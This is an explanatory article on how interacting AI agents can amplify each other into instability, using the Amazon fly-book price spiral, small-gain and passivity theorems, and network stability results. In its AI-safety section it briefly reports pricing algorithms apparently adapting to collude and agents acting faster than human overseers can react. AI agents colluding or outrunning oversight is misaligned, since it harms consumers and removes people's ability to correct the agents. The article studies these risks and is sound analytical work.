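# When interacting AI agents amplify each other into instability

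## What does it mean for AI agents to amplify each other?

An AI agent is a program that observes, decides and acts without a person approving each step. Some agents follow fixed rules, some learn from experience, and some run on a language model. Agents that react to one another form a feedback loop, which can amplify a small change until prices, messages or spending get out of control or swing without settling. Engineers have long dealt with the same problem in engines, aircraft and power grids using control theory, the branch of engineering that studies feedback. It provides exact conditions under which a loop cannot get out of control, but few researchers have yet applied them to AI agents.

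### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In April 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's Berkeley lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54. According to Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011), a seller called profnath offered one of the two new copies for $1,730,045.91, and a seller called bordeebook offered the other for $2,198,177.95.

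In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he kept reloading the page and worked out that each seller had a program that set its price by a fixed rule. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to slightly undercut bordeebook. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to cover buying the book elsewhere.

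One full round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. Starting from the first prices seen, the two rules give:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |
| 3 | $3,530,663 | $4,486,021 |
| 10 | $18,651,741 | $23,698,697 |

The price actually peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18, within $50 of the figure that ten rounds of multiplication give. At this rate, prices double about every three days. Nobody recorded where the climb began, but from a start near $135, prices would reach the peak in only about 51 rounds, meaning that nobody checked them for seven weeks.

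Neither program keeps raising its price when the other seller's price is fixed. If bordeebook's price stays at $100, profnath's program moves to $99.83 and stops, and if profnath's price stays at $100, bordeebook's program moves to $127.06 and stops. Testing either program alone would have revealed nothing alarming, because the runaway growth occurs only when the two programs respond to each other.

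### Gain, damping and delay

Åström and Murray's introductory textbook on control uses the word feedback for two or more systems that each influence the other. It warns that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning then becomes circular, so people have to analyse the system as a whole. That analysis starts with *gain*, the largest factor by which an agent can multiply a change in its input. Measured in dollars, profnath's program has a gain of 0.9983 and bordeebook's has a gain of 1.270589. The *loop gain* is the product of the gains around the loop, here 1.2684. Eisen wrote that all it took for the prices to keep rising was two sellers using "factors whose products were greater than 1".

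A *disturbance* is a change that enters from outside. For example, if a typing error adds a dollar to bordeebook's price, the price is $10.78 higher ten rounds later than it would have been. In runaway amplification, a disturbance grows each round until some limit stops it. In the booksellers' case, the limit was a person at profnath who eventually noticed.

The gain depends on the scale of measurement. When changes are measured in percentages, a 10% rise in one seller's price produces a 10% rise in the other's, so both gains are 1 and so is their product. The typing error then keeps its relative size forever, while the prices rise by 26.8% a round. The small-gain condition requires a loop gain below 1, and neither scale gives one.

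*Damping* is behaviour that shrinks a disturbance. If bordeebook's rule had been "$50 plus half of profnath's price", with profnath's rule unchanged, the loop gain would have been about 0.5, and the prices would have settled at $99.83 for bordeebook and $99.66 for profnath. A $10 error in bordeebook's price would shrink to $4.99 after one round, then $2.49, then $1.24. Control engineers call a system like this stable because bounded disturbances have bounded effects, which die out when the disturbances stop.

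A price ceiling does something different. In CNN's *Amazon seller lists book at $23,698,655.93* (2011), Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sold repricing software, said that floors and ceilings would easily have avoided the whole episode. They would have kept the price sane, but below the ceiling the loop gain would still be 1.2684, and the prices would have climbed until they hit it. Resetting the price has the same weakness. On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, yet by April 23, as Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, noted, the book was back up to $237.19. (That figure doesn't fall on a whole number of rounds from the reset prices, so somebody may have adjusted something in between.)

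The last basic quantity is *delay*, the time between an action and when its effect appears in what the agents observe. For the booksellers, delay only affected how fast the loop ran. With hourly repricing, the same ten rounds would have taken ten hours instead of ten days. In other loops, delay does more harm.

### Runaway growth, lasting oscillation and temporary growth

Suppose two agents manage a shared budget. One reports how far spending is above target, and the other cuts spending by that amount. If the report is up to date, an overspend of 10 disappears in one step. If the report is one step old, the second agent keeps correcting an error it has already corrected. The overspend goes 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, and then repeats indefinitely. The swings neither grow nor settle, even though the agents and their intentions haven't changed. They would die out if the second agent corrected only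 half of each reported error, and widen if it corrected more than the full error. Heating systems also respond late, so a good thermostat, as Åström and Murray point out, turns the heater off before the room reaches its target.

A disturbance can grow for a while, sometimes a lot, before it dies out, even in a system that is stable by every long-run test. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette, 2026) gives a minimal example with two quantities. The second decays at rate 2. The first decays at rate 1, but the second also feeds it with strength α. If the first starts at 0 and the second at 1, the first follows α(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)), which rises to a peak of α/4 when t is about 0.69 and then fades to zero. With α at 10, the peak is two and a half times the original disturbance. The decay rates stay at 1 and 2 however large α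 becomes, so anyone who checks only those rates will miss this temporary growth.

In a linear system, where effects stay proportional to causes, a bulge that always fades may matter only while it lasts. Real systems have thresholds, so a temporary bulge can have lasting effects. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (Asllani, Lambiotte and Carletti, 2018) describes a simulated network with two possible resting states. Temporary growth alone was enough to push the network from one state into the other, although the first state was stable. A trading firm that hits its loss limit while the bulge is still growing is in a similar position, though this is an analogy, since the simulation contains no AI agents. Formal stability therefore rules out runaway growth and self-sustaining oscillation, but it does not determine how large a disturbance gets before it fades.

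### Chains and loops

In the two-quantity example, the second quantity influences the first, but not the reverse. Asllani and colleagues found that the network structure behind temporary growth is most extreme where links run in only one direction and form no cycles.

A one-way chain of agents can therefore enlarge an error, but only by a limited amount. That limit is the product of the agents' gains, which is finite as long as each agent is stable by itself. In a chain of five agents, each with bordeebook's gain of 1.27, an error that enters at the top comes out about 3.3 times as large. If the last agent's output feeds back into the first, the error is multiplied by 3.3 again on each circuit and keeps growing.

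Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a chain of language-model rewrites in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles, in styles such as humour or prose for teenagers. After each rewrite, they tested how well GPT-3.5 could answer ten factual questions about the original article from the new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. These results come from a real model, though by now a very old one. No rewrite influenced an earlier one, so the experiment measures how errors accumulate along a chain, not whether two models that edit each other's text would drift without limit or settle.

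Agents can also loop endlessly without amplifying each other. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of the code of 6,549 language-model agent projects that found endless-loop failures in 47. Typically, a model's output fails a check, the program sends the request back to the same model, and nothing in the code limits the number of retries. In some of the frameworks scanned, the loop runs from agent to agent. The main damage is the bill for model calls, which grows by roughly the same amount each round, whereas the booksellers' prices grew by a constant factor.

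Some loops that look endless also turn out to depend on outside prompting. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone other than the owner asked two language-model agents to answer each other's posts, each time with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. It later emerged that a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. A self-sustaining loop would not have needed this, so the conversation was probably damped.

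### What mutual amplification is not

If a thousand trading agents read the same bad headline and each sells a hundred shares, the market has to absorb 100,000 shares at once, and the price may fall hard. This is a common reaction rather than mutual amplification, because no agent has reacted to any other. The two can be distinguished by imagining every link between the agents cut, which would eliminate mutual amplification but not a common reaction. The size of a common reaction depends on the number of agents and doesn't compound over time.

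Agents that share a price often amplify each other when they respond alike. Suppose each of 100 agents answers a $1 fall by selling enough to push the price down another 2 cents. If all 100 do this, the price falls another $2, twice the first fall. If half of them bought instead, the responses would cancel. Hammond and colleagues write that in events like the 2010 flash crash in US shares, synchronisation between agents can itself create the instability. They add that the problem could become much worse if a handful of leading AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

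Agents can also settle on a stable outcome that is bad for everybody else. When German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. Prices in such a market need not spiral. After a shock, they may well return to their previous level, which is too high.

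Used-book prices spiral down far more often than they spiral up as the fly book's did. Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, a bookseller's account of repricing software, says that most used-book prices take "a rapid race to the bottom", often to a penny, and that the seller's profit comes from the shipping charge. If two programs each price at 98% of the other, the loop gain in dollars is 0.96. The loop is stable by that measure because any disturbance dies out, but the price it settles toward is zero. A $50 book falls to a penny after about 210 rounds, or nine days at one round an hour.

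### How the worry entered AI safety

Most work on AI safety deals with one system at a time. Hammond and colleagues set out the risks that appear when there are many, and one of their seven risk factors is "destabilising dynamics". They propose treating a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time by definite rules. If the agents don't adapt, the quantities are their actions and the state of their surroundings. If they learn, their strategies also change, which can create new problems. For example, Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards, reliably finds the best policy under modest conditions when a single agent uses it, but can cycle without ever converging when several agents do.

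The paper lists feedback loops first among the things that can go wrong, followed by cycles, chaos, abrupt shifts in the behaviour of the whole group, and agents meeting conditions unlike those they trained on. Speed is a particular concern, because competition favours agents that act faster than their human overseers can react. A footnote describes the Amazon booksellers as an amusing and harmless case. Oddly, it is in the chapter on collusion, even though neither seller gained anything from a price that no one would pay, and the pages on feedback only refer back to it.

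When they wrote, most studies of unstable dynamics had used small abstract games and simple learning programs, and they knew of no observed chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. One of the few examples with large models they could cite was a visual demonstration from 2023, in which a researcher named Fort connected a version of GPT-4 that reads images to the image generator DALL-E 3, so that each worked from the other's output. Some starting inputs gave a stable sequence and others an unstable one. The booksellers' loop had the same gain at every price, but in a loop like Fort's, the gain measured from one starting point may be a poor guide to the gain from another.

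## When does the small-gain theorem rule out runaway amplification?

If the gains around a feedback loop multiply to less than 1, a disturbance shrinks with every trip around the loop and cannot run away. This is easy to see for two pricing rules that only multiply, and Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, proved it for feedback systems in general, including nonlinear and time-varying ones. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, trace this line of work back to the feedback amplifier that H.S. Black developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1927. They see the approach's strength as letting an engineer predict how a loop will behave from only rough information about its parts. That makes it attractive for AI agents, since nobody can write a language model's behaviour as a short equation.

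### The proof

Suppose two agents each react to the other's output. An agent's input or output over time is a signal, and its values are departures from normal. The proof uses the size of a whole signal, which is a single number such as the largest value it reaches. Another common measure, called energy, is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A signal of size zero means nothing unusual is happening.

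Let e1 be the size of what agent 1 receives up to some time T. It consists of agent 2's output plus an outside disturbance of size d1. Define e2 and d2 in the same way for agent 2. The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, and each agent's output is at most its gain, g1 or g2, times its input. Therefore

e1 ≤ d1 + g2·e2

e2 ≤ d2 + g1·e1

Substituting the second line into the first gives

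e1 ≤ d1 + g2·d2 + g1·g2·e1

The last term is what comes back to agent 1 after a full trip round the loop. Move it to the left and, provided that g1·g2 is below 1, divide:

e1 ≤ (d1 + g2·d2) / (1 − g1·g2)

The same steps give a bound for e2. This is essentially the proof in *Lecture 5 — Input–output stability*, from a control course at LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty. Since T doesn't appear on the right-hand side, the bound holds however long the loop runs.

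For the two Amazon booksellers, the divisor 1 − 1.2684 is negative, so the last step fails and there is no bound. With the damped rule, in which bordeebook charges $50 plus half of profnath's price, the loop gain is about 0.499 and the divisor about 0.501. A permanent $10 error in bordeebook's price can then shift that price by at most $19.97, and the shift does settle at that amount. A loop gain of 0.9 allows a disturbance to grow tenfold, and 0.99 a hundredfold. Both loops are stable, but the one with a gain of 0.99 could still exhaust a budget before anyone noticed.

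### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if each agent has a finite gain when it runs alone. An agent that keeps a running total does not have one. If it receives a steady shortfall of 1 and adds it to its order every round, it orders 1, then 2, then 3, and its output eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the input. An agent that switches from "hold" to "sell everything" after a tiny price change also lacks a finite gain if its normal state is right at the switching point.

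The loop must also have a solution. Teel and colleagues give an example where this can fail, in which two systems each instantly pass on their input unchanged. If two pricing agents instantly copy each other's price and one adds a dollar, no pair of prices satisfies both rules. Software agents mostly avoid this problem because each takes some time to react.

The proof covers only the period up to T because subtracting g1·g2·e1 from both sides is valid only if e1 is finite. Over a limited period it is, but whether it stays finite over an endless run is what the proof has to establish. Using this cut-off requires an agent's output up to T to depend only on its input up to T, a property called causality. According to Nagira, Hosoe and Hagiwara, in *Causality of General Input-Output Systems and Extended Small-Gain Theorem*, Zames didn't assume causality and instead built the cut-off into the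 definition of gain, which for some unusual systems gives a far larger number than later definitions do. AI agents satisfy the causality assumption, since a program can't react to a message it hasn't received.

The gain has to be measured over whole signals because agents have memory. Suppose agent A responds to a $1 rise that lasts one round by keeping its own price 40 cents higher for the next five rounds. Its response in any one round is never more than 0.4 of the rise. But if the $1 rise persists, the responses overlap and A's price ends up $2 higher, so its gain is 2. If A is connected to agent B, which passes on 0.6 of whatever it sees, the loop gain is 1.2 and a disturbance eventually grows by about 6.4% a round. Comparing inputs and outputs moment by moment would give a loop gain of 0.24 and wrongly suggest that the loop is very safe.

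For linear systems with signals measured by energy, LTH finds the gain by taking the largest amplification across oscillations of every frequency. An agent that barely responds to slow drifts may therefore still have a high gain because it amplifies a daily rhythm.

### Sign, delay and excess caution

The proof doesn't use the direction of an agent's response, because reversing a signal's sign doesn't change its size. An agent that buys when the price falls has the same gain as one that sells the same amount. A fixed delay doesn't change the gain either, because a signal that arrives an hour late has the same peak and energy as one that arrives on time. If the loop gain is below 1, no fixed delay can destabilise the loop.

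The theorem can't rule out runaway amplification in loops that break its finite-gain assumption. The two agents' shared budget, for example, has no finite gain because it accumulates every past correction. Correcting half of each reported error calms the swings when the reports are one step old, but makes the swings grow when the reports are three steps old.

The small-gain test is strict because it ignores the direction of responses. In an example from LTH, one component doubles a steady input but takes time to respond, and a second feeds K times the result back as a correction. The first component has a gain of 2, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for K below 1/2. Nyquist's test, which is exact, shows that the loop is stable for every K of zero or more. The small-gain condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Passivity, the other classical condition, takes account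 of direction and can show that many loops with strong responses are stable even though they fail the small-gain test.

The limit of 1/2 still matters because any K above it would make the loop unstable if the feedback reinforced errors instead of correcting them. Even with correcting feedback, a long enough delay destabilises the loop for any such K. At K = 1, a delay of about 1.6 times the component's own response time is enough.

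How overcautious the small-gain condition is depends on how much is known about the other side of the loop. Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, consider a known system connected to an unknown one that could be any system within a given gain limit. For a class of linear systems, they prove that the small-gain condition is then necessary, meaning that if it fails, some system within the limit makes the loop unstable. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* reaches a similar result for some nonlinear systems with fading memory, using a modified definition of gain. A company that releases an agent into a market full of other companies' agents is roughly in this position. For that company the condition is less overcautious than LTH's example suggests, because one of those agents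 might respond in the worst direction at the worst time.

### Responses that are not proportional

Many agents respond weakly to small changes and strongly to large ones, or the other way round. A single gain number must therefore cover the worst case across all sizes. *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications* (Jiang, Teel and Praly, 1994) replaces that number with a gain function γ(s), which gives the largest response to an input of size s. The small-gain condition is then that applying both agents' gain functions in turn to any disturbance size s must give a result smaller than s, by some margin.

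Their version also includes the agents' starting condition. A trading agent may begin the day with a large holding, and a language-model agent may begin with a long conversation in memory. In the classical theorem such leftovers don't appear explicitly. Jiang and colleagues build on *input-to-state stability*, a notion from the mathematician Eduardo Sontag. A system has this property if, at every time t,

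size of state at t ≤ β(size of starting state, t) + γ(largest input so far)

where β fades to zero as time passes. The effect of the starting state wears off, and what remains is limited by the input. When two such systems form a loop and their gain functions meet the condition, the combined system is input-to-state stable as well.

The condition may hold for disturbances of some sizes and fail for others. Suppose agent 1 halves whatever it receives, and agent 2 triples its input but never puts out more than 30. A disturbance of 1 entering agent 2 can come back as 1.5, then 2.25, and so on up to a limit of 15. A disturbance of 100 comes back as 15 immediately. When the condition holds only for large disturbances, as it does here, the theorem guarantees what Jiang and colleagues call *practical* stability. This adds a fixed amount to the bound, so the loop need not settle to zero, but without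 outside disturbances it ends up no higher than a level that doesn't depend on where it started. If the condition holds only for small disturbances, small ones die out, but the theorem gives no assurance about large ones. An agent that reacts little until a loss limit triggers heavy selling could easily fit this second case.

A loop gain below 1 does not guarantee that small inputs have small effects if the gain approaches 1 as disturbances grow. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, construct two identical systems, each with the gain function s(1 − e^(−s)). This is always less than s, so every disturbance comes back smaller, but for large s the difference is minute. A constant outside push of 0.00045 is enough to hold both systems at 10, and an even smaller push of about 0.00000004 can hold them at 20.

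*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of control systems that include a language model, applies input-to-state stability by treating the model's error as an outside disturbance, so that a bounded error has a bounded effect. This works if the size of the error doesn't depend on the rest of the system. If a model makes more mistakes when other agents' messages are confused, the extra mistakes are part of the loop and should be included in its gain.

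### From two agents to a network

With more than two agents, a disturbance can return by many routes. Dashkovskiy and colleagues therefore arrange the gains in a *gain matrix*, a table whose entry in row i and column j limits how strongly agent j's output moves agent i's. If Γ is this matrix, e the list of the agents' disturbance sizes and d the list of outside disturbances, the earlier inequalities become

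e ≤ d + Γe

Repeated substitution gives d + Γd + Γ²d + Γ³d and so on. The second term contains everything that has passed through one link, and the third everything that has passed through two. The sum is finite whenever the matrix's *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius determines how fast a disturbance grows or shrinks in the long run under repeated multiplication. Dashkovskiy and colleagues prove that a network of input-to-state stable systems with proportional gains is itself input-to-state stable if the spectral radius is below 1.

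For two agents, the spectral radius is the square root of g1·g2, so the network condition reduces to the original one. In a one-way chain, the table has zeros on its diagonal and everywhere on one side of it, so the spectral radius is zero however large the gains are, and the chain always meets the condition. It may still enlarge an error considerably, as the five-agent chain with gains of 1.27 did.

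The small-gain theorem is workable for large groups partly because it ignores phase, which describes how far a response lags behind its input. Tests that use phase as well as size are harder to extend to networks. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) explains that limits on size multiply along a route of any length, but limits on phase don't combine so simply when three or more systems are involved.

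Units also need attention, because a gain depends on them. Suppose agent 1's output is in dollars and agent 2's is in shares, and that agent 1 moves its price by $5 for each share agent 2 trades, while agent 2 trades 0.1 shares for each dollar. The gains are 5 and 0.1, and the loop gain is 0.5. If the dollars become cents, the gains become 500 and 0.001, and the product is still 0.5. Every conversion factor that enters on the way into an agent cancels on the way out, and the same holds for any loop in a larger network. (Switching from dollars to percentages did change the booksellers' loop gain, because the conversion between them changes as the price moves.)

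This freedom to choose units helps with checking the condition. Dashkovskiy and colleagues show that the spectral radius is below 1 exactly when some choice of units makes the gains in each row of the table add up to less than 1. In the example, units of $7 turn the gains into about 0.71 and 0.70. Once the developers agree on such units, each can check their own agent's row without knowing how the other agents work. *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) uses weights similar to these units for games in which each player adjusts its own strategy. In those games, the curvature of each player's own objective has to outweigh the influence of the other players.

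Engineers can also split up the work of finding the gains. *Small-gain analysis of exponential incremental input/output-to-state stability for large-scale distributed systems* (2026) proposes a method in which the number and size of the calculations depend only on the individual subsystems. A direct check of the whole network quickly becomes intractable as the network grows. In the paper's numerical example, the small-gain condition was less strict when the gains came from energy-like functions of each subsystem's state. A stable network may therefore fail the test because the measure used to find its gains was poorly chosen.

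Researchers have mostly yet to work out when the small-gain theorem rules out runaway amplification between AI agents. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves stability conditions for one AI agent in a feedback loop and leaves groups of agents to later research. One difficulty it mentions is that the conditions for a group may depend on settings that different agents control, such as how fast each one adapts.

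### Eleven agents that pass every pairwise test

In an invented example, 11 agents set prices in rounds. Each round, every agent changes its price by 0.12 times the sum of the other ten agents' changes in the previous round.

Any two of these agents by themselves have a loop gain of 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.0144. A $1 error in one causes a 12-cent error in the other, which comes back as 1.4 cents and keeps shrinking toward zero. All 55 possible pairs pass the small-gain test, with a loop gain about one-seventieth of the limit of 1.

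With all 11 connected, each agent hears from ten others, and the spectral radius is 10 × 0.12, or 1.2. If every price is $1 too high in one round, the error grows to $1.20 in the next, then $1.44, and about $38 after 20 rounds.

A single error at one agent looks more innocent. Start with $1 at one agent and nothing at the others:

| Round | The agent with the error | Each of the other ten |
|---|---|---|
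| 0 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| 1 | $0.00 | $0.12 |
| 2 | $0.14 | $0.13 |
| 5 | $0.23 | $0.23 |
| 10 | $0.56 | $0.56 |
| 14 | $1.17 | $1.17 |
| 30 | $21.58 | $21.58 |

After one round, the original error is gone and no price is off by more than 12 cents, but the sum of the errors has risen to $1.20. Someone who watched only the largest error would miss this growth and think the group had absorbed the original error. By round 14, every agent is further off than the first one was at the start.

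Testing the agents in groups of three or four wouldn't have revealed the instability. A group of nine has a spectral radius of 0.96 and is stable, though a lasting disturbance that hits all nine can grow 25-fold before it levels off. Adding a tenth agent raises the spectral radius to 1.08 and makes the group unstable. The tenth agent is identical to the others and has passed the same tests, so examining it alone wouldn't show why.

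Pairwise testing can still be useful if testers record how strongly each agent affects each other one, not just a pass or fail. They can then fill in the gain matrix and calculate the 1.2 before connecting the whole group. This assumes that an agent's response to ten others at once is no more than the sum of its responses to each. A language-model agent that ignores one complaint but acts on three would violate that assumption, and only tests with several partners at once would reveal it. A limit on each agent's total response to all the others is safer than a limit per partner, because a per-partner limit allows a larger total as the group grows. For these 11 agents, keeping the total below 1 means keeping each link below 0.1.

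A spectral radius of 1.2 means the theorem gives no guarantee. Whether the group is unstable depends on the directions of the responses, which the gain matrix doesn't record. Here all the agents move with the others, so price changes keep growing. If they all moved against the others by the same amounts, every price would overshoot, and the swings would grow by 20% a round. If some moved with the others and some against, many of the effects could cancel.

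### Large random networks

A well-known result from ecology addresses how much cancels out. In 1972, Robert May used what *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) calls a toy model to argue that complex ecosystems are less stable than simple ones, contrary to what many ecologists then believed. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) describes the model as having S species, each of which would return to its normal numbers at rate 1 if left alone. Any species affects any other with probability C, and the strength of the effect is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. For large S, the system is almost certainly stable if σ√(SC) is below 1 and almost certainly unstable if it is above 1.

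With 11 agents, a link between every pair and link strengths of +0.12 or −0.12 at random, σ√(SC) is about 0.40. Links of the same strength that all had the same sign gave 1.2. Under May's rule, a group with random signs would become unstable at about 70 members, compared with 10 when everyone responds alike. Random positive and negative effects partly cancel, so their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of agents, rather than in proportion to that number as it does when all the signs match.

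May's result also differs from the small-gain theorem in that it describes what is typical of systems drawn at random, so an individual system may be an exception. It covers only small disturbances near a resting point and leaves out delay. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability for any particular system that meets its condition, with any signs and any fixed delays, and for disturbances of any size over which the gains hold. However, many stable systems do not meet that condition. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (2026) brings the two approaches closer by restating May's problem as a search for certificates (mathematical evidence that a given system is stable) rather than a limit on its eigenvalues.

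The main objection to May's result is that real networks aren't random. May himself regarded randomness as a starting point, and the lecture notes quote his call to work out the "devious strategies of nature" that keep real ecosystems stable. Allesina and Tang identified one such strategy in predator–prey pairs, whose members affect each other in opposite directions. More prey supports more predators, which then reduce the prey. With a tenth of the possible links present and σ at 0.5, random networks violate the stability condition once they reach 41 species. Networks of predator–prey pairs violate it only at 303, and networks in which the members of each pair affect each other in the same direction violate it at just 15. These figures come from formulas that agreed well with simulations of thousands of random networks.

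But structure doesn't always help. When Allesina and Tang arranged predator–prey links as in a realistic food web, the networks became less likely to be stable. If every effect is positive, stability depends on the total effect each species receives from the others. For the 11 agents, that total is again 1.2.

These models describe species, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. An agent that writes and another that corrects its errors resemble prey and predator, because more errors lead to more corrections, which then reduce the errors. Many trading agents built on the same language model would probably respond alike and so resemble the all-positive case.

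## When does passivity rule it out even if agents respond strongly?

Unlike the small-gain theorem, *passivity* takes into account the direction of an agent's response. A system is passive if it cannot give out more of an energy-like quantity than it has stored and received. If both parts of a loop are passive and one pushes back against the other, the loop cannot run away, however strongly they respond.

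### Storage and supply

The idea comes from electrical circuits. A resistor turns power into heat and a capacitor stores it, but neither can produce any. The power flowing into each is the voltage across it times the current through it. Borja and Ortega (2026), in *Introduction to Passivity-based Control*, give the general definition. A system with input u and output y is passive if it has a *storage function* S, which depends on its internal state and is never negative, such that

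S at time t ≤ S at the start + the total of u × y up to time t

Control theorists call u × y the *supply rate*. The system takes something in when the rate is positive and gives something out when it is negative. Since S can't fall below zero, the system can't give out more than the initial amount plus whatever it has taken in.

The stored quantity doesn't have to be physical energy. *Dissipative Dynamical Systems* (Willems, 2007) describes the supply rate as the rate at which "a relevant quantity" flows into the system, which stores part of it and loses the rest. Finding a storage function can be hard, but *Dissipative Systems Theory* (van der Schaft, 2017) proves that one exists exactly when the amount that can be extracted from each starting state is limited. If an agent isn't passive, the right inputs could extract an unlimited amount from at least one starting state.

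A toy market shows how this works. Let x be the gap in dollars between a share's price and its normal level. Left alone, the gap closes at a rate of 1 per hour, so 37% of it remains after an hour. Traders' orders push the price by u dollars an hour:

dx/dt = −x + u

Engineers call this response a lag and write it as 1/(s+1). If the output is x and the storage function is S = x²/2, then

dS/dt = x · dx/dt = ux − x²

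The supply rate is ux, and the market loses x² on top of that, so it is passive with something to spare.

An agent that keeps a running total of its input has no finite gain, but it is passive. If the total x grows at a rate equal to the input u, then x²/2 changes at exactly the rate ux, with no loss.

### Adding the two storage functions

The *passivity theorem* concerns two passive systems in a loop in which the second opposes the first. System 1 receives an outside disturbance e1 minus system 2's output, and system 2 receives an outside disturbance e2 plus system 1's output:

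u1 = e1 − y2

u2 = e2 + y1

To prove the theorem, add the two storage functions. Their sum can't grow faster than u1·y1 + u2·y2, which is

(e1 − y2)·y1 + (e2 + y1)·y2 = e1·y1 + e2·y2

The terms in y1·y2 cancel because whatever one system gives out, the other takes in. Without outside disturbances the right-hand side is zero, so the combined storage never rises. If storage increases with the size of the departures from normal, as x²/2 does, those departures can't grow without limit, whatever the gains.

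The combined storage may also never fall. Suppose one agent lowers a price at a rate equal to the excess stock, and another adds stock at a rate equal to the price's excess over normal. Both agents keep running totals, so they are passive but lose none of their storage. A price error of $10 becomes a stock error of 10 units, then a price error of −$10, and the cycle repeats forever. Willems (1972) proved a general form of the theorem in *Dissipative dynamical systems part I*. *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis* (2021) points out that the theorem guarantees that the resting state is stable, but not that the system returns to it.

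For disturbances to die out, something in the loop must lose storage. A system is *output strictly passive* if it loses at least ε·y² for some ε above zero. *Converse passivity theorems* (Khong and van der Schaft, 2017) shows by the same addition that if system 1 has this property, system 2 is passive and e1 is the only outside disturbance, then the size of y1 is at most 1/ε times the size of e1. The system's internal state must also fade whenever its output stays at zero, a property called *detectability*, because otherwise a hidden imbalance could persist.

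In the stock example, the swings die out if the price error shrinks by itself at a rate of 0.1 a day. The combined storage then falls whenever the price is off normal, and the price can't stay at normal while the stock is wrong, because the first agent keeps changing the price. The swings halve about every 14 days.

### A trader who buys falls and one who sells them

A trader joins the toy market and places orders that push the price by $5 an hour for every dollar of gap. The market has a gain of 1 and the trader a gain of 5, so the loop gain is 5 and the small-gain test fails whichever way the trader trades.

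If the trader buys when the price is below normal and sells when it is above, u is −5x and the gap follows dx/dt = −6x. This loop has a *pole* at −6, so the gap shrinks at a rate of 6 per hour. If the trader does the reverse, u is +5x, the pole is at +4, and the gap grows.

| Trader's response to a $1 fall | Loop gain | Pole | Size of the fall after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys, pushing the price up $5 an hour | 5 | −6 | $0.002 |
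| Does nothing | 0 | −1 | $0.37 |
| Sells, pushing the price down $0.80 an hour | 0.8 | −0.2 | $0.82 |
| Sells, pushing the price down $5 an hour | 5 | +4 | $54.60 |

The two traders respond equally strongly, but their supply rates have opposite signs. Each trader's input is the gap x, and its output is the selling pressure it adds. The trader who buys falls adds pressure 5x, so its supply rate is 5x², which is never negative, and the trader is passive. The trader who sells into falls has a supply rate of −5x². It would have to draw on its store whenever the price is off normal, and no finite store could sustain that, so this trader is not passive.

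If the trader who buys when the price falls responded with a strength of 500, the pole would move to −501. The system also stays stable with more such traders. With ten of them at strength 5, the pole is at −51. When passive agents all trade against the same price, their combined effect is more damping, unlike that of the 11 pricing agents, which was instability. Van der Schaft proves the theorem for any number of parts, provided that their supply rates sum to zero or less.

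The theorem doesn't require agents to respond with constant strength, and real agents don't. A trader without memory is passive if it never buys when the price is above normal or sells when it is below. Applying this test requires knowing the normal price, which nobody knows in a real market. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version, *incremental* dissipativity, which compares any two possible courses of events instead of measuring departures from one resting point. A trader who always sells more at a higher price than at a lower one meets the passive form of this condition, wherever the normal price is. A trader who buys as the price falls, then sells everything on reaching a loss limit, does not meet it.

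### Surplus and shortage

In the table, the trader who sells into falls with a strength of 0.8 isn't passive, yet the loop is stable because the market loses more than the trader adds. *Passivity indices* put numbers on this. In the version used by Huang, Häberle and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems*, the supply rate becomes

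u·y − ν·u² − ρ·y²

where ν is the input index and ρ the output index. A positive index is a surplus of passivity and a negative one a shortage. One system's output is the other's input, so when the storage functions are added, each system's output index combines with the other's input index. If neither sum is negative, the combined storage can't rise.

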